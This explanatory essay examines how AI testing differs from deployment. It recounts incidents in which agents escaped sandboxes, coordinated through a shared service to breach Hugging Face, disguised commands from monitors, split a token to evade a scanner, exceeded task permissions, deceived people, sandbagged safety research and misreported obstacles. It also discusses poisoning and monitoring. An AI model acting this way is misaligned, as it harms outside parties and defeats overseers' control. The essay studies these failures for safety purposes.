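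Privacy rules limit which conversations the simulation can use. For the main experiments, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information automatically and published only totals and comparisons. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface. For technical reasons, they excluded conversations with attached files. Their results may therefore miss problems that occur mainly in companies or when people share documents. Adding these conversations would make the sample more representative but would reduce privacy.

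Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside evaluators can therefore use public data for a rough check, but the companies hold the data needed for a more accurate one.

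Evaluators can also rewrite existing tests to look more like real use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrites 371 role-playing prompts, which raises their realism by an average of 30% as measured by a linear probe, and then compares a model's answers to the original and rewritten prompts. If the answers differ, the cause may be the new wording and not that the model is less aware of being tested. In experiments by Nayan and colleagues, even neutral paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 out of 36 models on questions about whether developers were overseeing them. Evaluators who rewrite a test therefore also need paraphrases that change the wording but look as artificial as the original.

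## What have failures outside the laboratory shown about the tests before them?

A company can also test a new model on real users before releasing it to everyone. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did well in such a trial, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of the full release. Artificial test prompts can't fully explain why testing missed the problem, because the trial involved ordinary users.

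### An update that its test users liked

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests done before the full release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets, covered mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users received the update in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

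OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' vague doubts, and it relied on the results. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

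OpenAI's trial of the GPT‑4o update assumed that a model users approve of is a good model. Its inputs came from real use, so they differed little from those the model would receive after release, but the scoring counted flattering answers as successes. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely and still not measured sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a trial on 1% of them, or 5 million people, would have had this flaw.

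The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured ratings that the model had learned to earn. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Another assumption was that changes that worked well separately would also work well together. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. If testers noticed a change in tone only when it exceeded 5 points on some scale, four changes of 2 points each would pass separately but add up to 8. OpenAI did evaluate the merged model, but its tests had no score for sycophancy.

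OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. This is reasonable, but the company published no scores and did not report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

### A sealed test with a way out

The GPT-4o tests missed a fault that appeared after release. In July 2026, a test itself caused harm when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. For the evaluation, OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work in its products, to measure the most its models could do.

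The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service. Agents found a way through this service to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

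OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without a direct internet connection was isolated, even though it could reach a service with outside access. It had also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared service. About 700 of them joined the attack.

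Communication of this kind changes the risk because one agent's discovery can help all the others. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. On average, only one agent would get out if they were isolated, but if they can exchange messages, the other 999 may follow the first one out.

OpenAI's evaluation also included tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group. If that percentage counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks (198/0.93), including at most 15 of the 700 that some model had solved. This association is strong, but it may partly reflect how long the agents worked. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, and agents probably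 work longest on tasks they cannot solve.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the answers would have passed even though the models had not shown the ability being tested.

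The reports also seem to disagree about how far developers could trust the records. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that finally reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they do.

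### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to be stopped. The shared service failed on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet another way the next day.

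OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The model's training had gone wrong before the evaluation began. The research model had trained while agents could use the earlier, unintended routes, and some faulty tasks had rewarded it for exceeding its permissions. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a local website show a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model.

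The breach does not show how often OpenAI's products would behave this way. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. A test that leaves out difficult conditions usually understates the risk in use, but this evaluation left out safeguards, so the models may have been more dangerous in it than they would be in a product. However, OpenAI ran these experiments itself and designed them after it knew which behaviour to look for.

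METR's evidence is more independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were too long to read in full, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions.

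### Internet access by mistake and by design

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because the organisation that ran the environment had mistakenly left internet access open, although the instructions told the models they had none. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

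The test was designed on the assumption that its instructions were true, but they wrongly described the environment as simulated. Anthropic suspects that the models dismissed later evidence that it was real. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. If the models did believe that nobody could be harmed, treating the scenario as fiction made them more dangerous. Anthropic also blames recklessness, because a model was willing to act harmfully on the real internet to solve a test. Anthropic has not yet established when the models recognised that the systems were real, so it cannot yet say how much each factor contributed.

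The *Incident Report* from Britain's AISI describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The table breaks down these actions by model.

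| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

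The problem was less regular than it looks in the table. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs by Mythos 5 were not nine independent failures. If the 44 clean runs by the other five models were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% on those models' average failure rate.

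AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also thought that models with alignment training did not need to be told not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. Agents also exceeded their limits in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the failures.

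### Why testing can be a form of deployment

Only the developers of a malware detector see the verdicts it produces in testing. But an agent takes actions when it is tested, and if it can reach a real system, those actions have the same effects as they would after release, so for that system's owner the agent is already in use.

Developers usually test a model before deciding whether it is safe to deploy. With an agent, they have to decide how to contain the test before they have measured what the agent can do. They can base the containment on what earlier models could do, as AISI did, but a new model may be more capable. The danger is greatest in evaluations like these, which remove safeguards to find the limits of a model's abilities.

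Rare failures become more likely as the number of runs grows. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If each run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm, 30,000 runs would lead to three such events on average. A company can therefore cause harm by testing a model it never releases.

Rewarding a harmful action during training makes a model more likely to repeat it. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations partly based on the summer's incidents, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much. This comparison is evidence that the training caused the misbehaviour, but ordinary training contains a smaller share of faulty tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April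 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them, though not all of these problems were opportunities to cheat.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent contacted a public chatbot during training, although it should have been offline. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. An alarm limits harm only if a person or an automatic control can stop the agent in time. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools.

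### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. It was not the model involved in the September training incident. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor when OpenAI tested it. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

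Mint reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness", meaning that it tried harder on difficult tasks. This persistence would raise its score on a test of completed work, but in the Hugging Face incident persistent agents had turned to forbidden methods. OpenAI therefore needed to measure separately whether the model finished a task and whether it stayed within its permissions. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had let good results outweigh doubts about behaviour. This time the doubts came from tests that measured the behaviour, and OpenAI based its decision on them.

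The evidence that the tests worked is indirect, because nobody knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in use. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell how much worse it did. But the tests succeeded in practice, in that they gave the company a specific reason to stop the release.

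OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in honest reporting, among other areas, and without comparable scores for the two models it is unclear how far OpenAI had solved the problem.

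GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had released before both, had a fault that OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag as misalignment. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers using the model for safety research noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then built a test with matched programming tasks. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that this was strategic. He suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but avoid refusing openly.

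Simulation can find some of these problems without exposing real people to them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which every target was simulated. The model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and AISI notes that awareness of the simulation may have affected the results. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the models differ than of how often customers would see such attacks.

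### What incident collections can show about attacks

None of these failures began with an attacker poisoning the training data or manipulating model selection. Researchers use collections of reported incidents to find out how often such attacks happen. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels its case studies as exercises or incidents. An exercise shows that an attack can work, but not that a criminal has used it. Much of the evidence about attacks on selection and training comes from exercises, including those in which IBM replaced models in its clients' registries and Unit 42 took over abandoned publisher names.

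ATLAS also records an incident similar to the malware example. Somebody uploaded many automatically altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service whose files security companies use to build and improve their detectors. Some products classified the copies as ransomware even though many of them did not run. The person responsible is unknown, so this could have been a deliberate attempt at poisoning or an experiment. The purpose of the malicious files on Hugging Face is also uncertain, though they looked like trials of a technique. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage, although it was neither an exercise nor an attack that any person had ordered.

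An event enters a collection only if somebody notices it, recognises its cause and makes it public. Suppose attackers use evasion and poisoning 1,000 times each in a year. If victims notice 20% of the evasion attacks and 1% of the poisoning attacks, and publish 10% of those they notice, the collection will contain 20 cases of evasion and one of poisoning. Attacks on selection and training are especially easy to miss because the resulting model can seem normal. Faults without an attacker can also stay hidden. For example, only outside researchers with their own patient data found the weaknesses of the first sepsis model.

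Finding one incident also prompts people to look for others. Anthropic searched its own evaluations for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, and AISI began auditing its past evaluations after finding incidents of its own. A cluster of reports in one summer may therefore reflect more searching as well as more failures.

Companies have reasons to publish little. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, and six reports of behaviour from the previous six months. California later sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state claims the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The two figures may not be counts of the same thing, and the second is an allegation, but the gap shows how much a count depends on who decides what to include.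 METR acknowledges considering whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

News reports of weak security can also suggest an opportunity for attack without showing that anyone used it. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* ("OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees. The security problems revealed") relays a Reuters report from November 2026. Unnamed sources told Reuters that researchers often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change. OpenAI says it periodically reviews the security of its internal tools. Someone who could alter such a tool might be able to change a test result without touching the model, but the report describes no case of this.

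Incident collections are better for learning how systems fail than for estimating how often, because they rarely include the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. AISI's report does include this number, but only for one evaluation. Details of training are also often missing. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

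## What brings testing closer to use, and how well does it work?

Investigators can trace a failure to its cause only if the developers kept records of the data, the model versions and what each version did in use. Developers can release a new model gradually, watch for changes in its performance and return to an earlier version. They can do all of this without first knowing whether a fault came from an attacker, a rounding step or a change in customers' habits.

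### Records and access

ETSI's standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers who train on public data to document where the data came from and how they used it. They should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. ETSI's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If researchers find that someone posted poisoned comments on 500 websites in March, a developer with these records can look up which of its models trained on those pages. Without them, it would have to search the text itself, which it could do only if it knew what the poison looked like.

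NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones, and having anyone who revises a dataset sign the new version. Models can also pass faults to other models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"), OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers.

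Similar precautions would protect model selection, because an attacker who uses MOSHI has to alter the validation set. Developers who record the set's hash when they create it and check it before they compare models will notice any later change. They can also restrict who can edit the set. The hash does not reveal changes made before the developers computed it, and a file from a known source can still contain altered examples. ETSI gives no measurements of how many attacks these measures prevent, so the case for them rests on expert judgement.

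### Running the new model unseen

In a shadow run, a new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old model's outputs have any effect. The hospitals in Massachusetts did something similar when they ran a sepsis model without showing doctors its scores. A shadow run measures the new model on inputs from Q instead of P. When two malware detectors disagree on a file, exactly one is wrong, so analysts can compare the detectors by labelling only the files on which they disagree. If they disagree on 2,000 of a million files, and the new detector is wrong on 600 of these and the old one on 1,400, the new detector makes 800 fewer errors, so its loss is 0.08 percentage points lower. The analysts learn nothing about files that both detectors get wrong.

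A shadow run doesn't show how well a new detector will work once attackers can study it. During the run, attackers see only the old detector's verdicts and design their files to get past that detector, so the new one may look better than it will later. To run an agent in shadow, developers have to simulate its tools, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding sessions.

### A staged release, worked through

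In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of users and widens access as results come in. The company has to decide what failure rate is too high, how much use to allow at each stage, and how many reports of failure will stop the release.

Take a service with a million uses a day. The company gives the new model 1% of them on the first day, 10% on the second and all of them from the third. Users or monitoring software report half of the serious failures, and the company will stop if it has at least three reports before the third day. The first two days bring 110,000 uses. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, the expected number of reports is

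m = 110,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 5.5.

If failures are independent, the number of reports roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and

Probability(at least three reports) = 1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2) ≈ 91%.

The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Failure rate | Expected reports before day three | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000, but only a fifth of reports arrive in time | 1.1 | 10% |
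| 1 in 100,000 | 0.55 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 0.003% |

Suppose the company regards one failure in 100,000 uses as acceptable. The rule then stops a bad model 91% of the time and an acceptable one 1.8% of the time. Stopping at the first report would catch 99.6% of the bad models but would also stop 42% of the acceptable ones.

The second row shows how much depends on failures being reported quickly. A company that widens access faster than reports come in is not really staging its release. The last row might describe a rarer and more dangerous kind of failure, which would happen about once a day after full release. Extending the 10% stage to 30 days would raise the chance of stopping the release because of it from 0.003% to 19%. The company would then need a higher limit for more common, less serious failures, since the longer stage would produce more reports of these too.

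The calculation assumes that the first users resemble the later ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models first to selected partners. This limits the harm a bad model can do, but selected partners are unlikely to attack the model, so their experience is weak evidence of how it will withstand attackers. Even if the first users are a random sample, an attacker with a backdoor can wait for the full release before using the trigger. A stopping rule also only works on failures that somebody counts, and nobody counted sycophancy in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

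### A staged release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company had given some employees a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the scanner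 never checked the whole token.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

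This is evidence that a limited release can work, but it is a single case, which OpenAI reported about itself without giving failure rates. The replays covered situations that OpenAI knew about when it built the safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of misconduct. A staged release also does not cover evaluations, such as the one that led to the breach of Hugging Face.

OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the stages back to research. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of a model's alignment. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models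 repeatedly try to escape. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

### What rollback can undo

Rollback, which means replacing a faulty model with an earlier version, limits failures only if the company acts quickly. In the example above, a model that fails once in 10,000 uses causes 100 failures a day at full release. If the company takes two days to recognise the problem and one to restore the old model, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model will cause about 300 failures. The two trial stages would have caused 11 on average.

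Some effects outlast the model that caused them. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised submission to GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used its method, and six later records on the benchmark cite it. It may also be impossible to recover a file that an agent has deleted or retract a secret it has published.

The earlier version can have the same fault. If a backdoor came from data that the developers collected two years ago, every model since then may contain it, and the developers need records of the data to know how far back to go. An old malware detector also misses newer malware, and attackers have had longer to study the detector. ETSI requires companies to create and test a recovery plan, but only recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state".

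### One drift test, step by step

Drift detection looks for changes in a model's inputs or outputs after release. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one standard method. For a malware detector that gives each file a score between 0 and 1, the developers could use it as follows:

1. Save the scores of n = 10,000 files from a period when the detector worked well.
2. Each week, collect the scores of m = 10,000 new files.
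3. For every possible score t, compute the share of old scores at or below t, F_old(t), and the same share of new scores, F_new(t).
4. Find the largest gap between the two, D = max |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds 1.36 · √((n + m)/(n·m)), which is about 0.019 here.

If 70% of the old scores and 66% of the new ones are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.04 and the test raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, the test still raises an alarm by chance about 5% of the time, which is two or three times a year if it runs weekly.

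The test needs no labels, so it gives an early warning, but it does not show whether the detector has become less accurate. A new group of customers who play games may change the scores without causing errors. Pure concept shift does not raise D at all, even if it makes the detector wrong about every file. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so the developers cannot calculate this month's loss accurately until next year. Analysts can label a small random sample sooner, but they will make mistakes on the hardest files.

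Attackers can also stay below the threshold. If 1% of this week's files are a new kind of malware and the rest have not changed, the new files can change F_new by at most 0.01, whatever their scores. The detector could miss all 100 of them, and the test would usually not raise an alarm. With about 37,000 files in each set, the threshold would fall to 0.01, but malware that imitates harmless files closely enough to get the same range of scores would still be hard to notice.

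The result also depends on which old scores the developer uses for comparison. Some developers might compare each week's scores with the previous week's, to avoid alarms about gradual, harmless change. An attacker who shifts the scores by 0.01 a week could then move them by 0.1 in ten weeks while each weekly gap stays around half the threshold. ETSI recommends that operators watch for drift and for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour, but its standard specifies no test, threshold or detection rate.

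### What monitoring costs

A monitor examines individual inputs, outputs or actions, so it can catch a rare event that would barely change an average. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a likely serious violation within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running a model.

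In the training incident of 20 September 2026, the alert came within the 30-minute target, but OpenAI was much slower to stop the run. False alarms can slow a response. Suppose a monitor watches a million sessions, of which ten are harmful. If it catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would need about 500 hours to investigate them all at 30 minutes each. Automated investigators can reduce this work, but they will also dismiss some correct alarms.

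Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because the company has to inspect, and often store, what people type. Logs that help investigators also contain private conversations, which an intruder or a curious employee might read. ETSI requires operators to log users' actions and to tell users how their data will be used, including whether employees may review it. The NSA guidance recommends access controls, encryption, secure deletion and masking, which replaces private details with realistic substitutes. Each of these measures has a drawback. If a company keeps only 1% of its logs to protect privacy, and a rare fault appears in ten sessions, the chance that it kept a log of even one of them is only about 10%. A ledger that nobody can alter also conflicts with a duty to delete personal data, unless the company keeps the data elsewhere and puts only hashes in the ledger.

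### Learning from live data

Developers often want to train on recent inputs, because these come from Q. But anyone who uses the product can then contribute training data. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to change the behaviour of GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning. If a similar number were enough here, an attacker who got ten examples a week into the training data would need at most nine weeks. In a service that adds 10,000 conversations a week, those ten would be 0.1% of the new data, far too few for the drift test to detect.

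ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It also suggests limiting how fast customers can query a model, partly to prevent rapid poisoning. NSA and its partners advise validating the model again whenever it takes in new data or feedback. Developers should not rely on live data alone for this validation, because an attacker may have contributed to it. They can also use an older test set with a recorded hash, which an attacker could not have influenced recently, although it measures performance on older inputs.

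Waiting before training on new data gives developers time to remove suspicious accounts and correct labels. It also leaves the model out of date for longer, so a company facing new malware every day may have to accept more risk of poisoning than one whose data change slowly.

### Which rules are binding?

Companies have to follow EN 304 223 only if a contract or a law requires it, but anyone who claims to comply with it must meet its "shall" provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards; this deadline did not apply to developers. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. The table separates some of ETSI's requirements from its recommendations.

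| "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|
| Test a system's security before release | Use independent security testers |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for drift, poisoning and breaches |
| Protect training and test data from unauthorised access | Monitor a model's internal states where this helps |

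The standard has no provision for shadow runs or staged releases. Its closest recommendation is that developers help operators prepare for changes, for example by giving them preview access.

The joint guidance on data security is advice too. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

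The EU's AI Act is law, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of these systems to test them before sale against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9), and to use sufficiently representative training, validation and test data (Article 10). Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained models and altered inputs. After sale, providers must collect and analyse performance data (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). The Act does not set a maximum failure rate for all systems, so a company still has to decide how many clean trials are enough.

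The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of these duties. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A sepsis model sold in Europe would probably belong to the second group, and an ordinary malware detector would probably belong to neither.

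It is less clear when monitoring after sale becomes compulsory. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a postponement of most duties in Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to some AI systems in regulated products. Providers of these products therefore shouldn't assume that the postponement covers monitoring.

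### Safety cases for training

Nuclear and aviation companies have long written safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe these as structured arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Unlike a list of results in a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results and the safeguards together make the remaining risk acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying models.

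OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

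According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), the developers' argument has to cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone from another team looks for gaps in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause, notify affected outsiders and publish its findings.

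The automatic pause only partly addresses a weakness that the September incident exposed. If a staff member acknowledged an alert and then took two hours to decide, the pause would not happen and the agent would keep running. Pausing training until somebody clears the alert would be safer, but each false alarm would waste computing time.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, since a model may fail in a way that isn't listed. He also wants vetoes for the board and technical staff, and wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The last proposal would give the company much more information. If containment stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts,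 a company that counts only successful escapes will record one incident for every 100 attempts it could have learned from.

thezvi also quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan. In his view, OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and tries to keep incidents few, when it should train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems. No test can provide an absolute guarantee, but the objection correctly identifies who bears the risk. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's own managers decide how much risk is acceptable, although an escaped agent may harm people who had no part in the decision.

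The guidelines are voluntary. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties under Californian and EU law. It covers models that the company has released, but it covers models in internal use only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.
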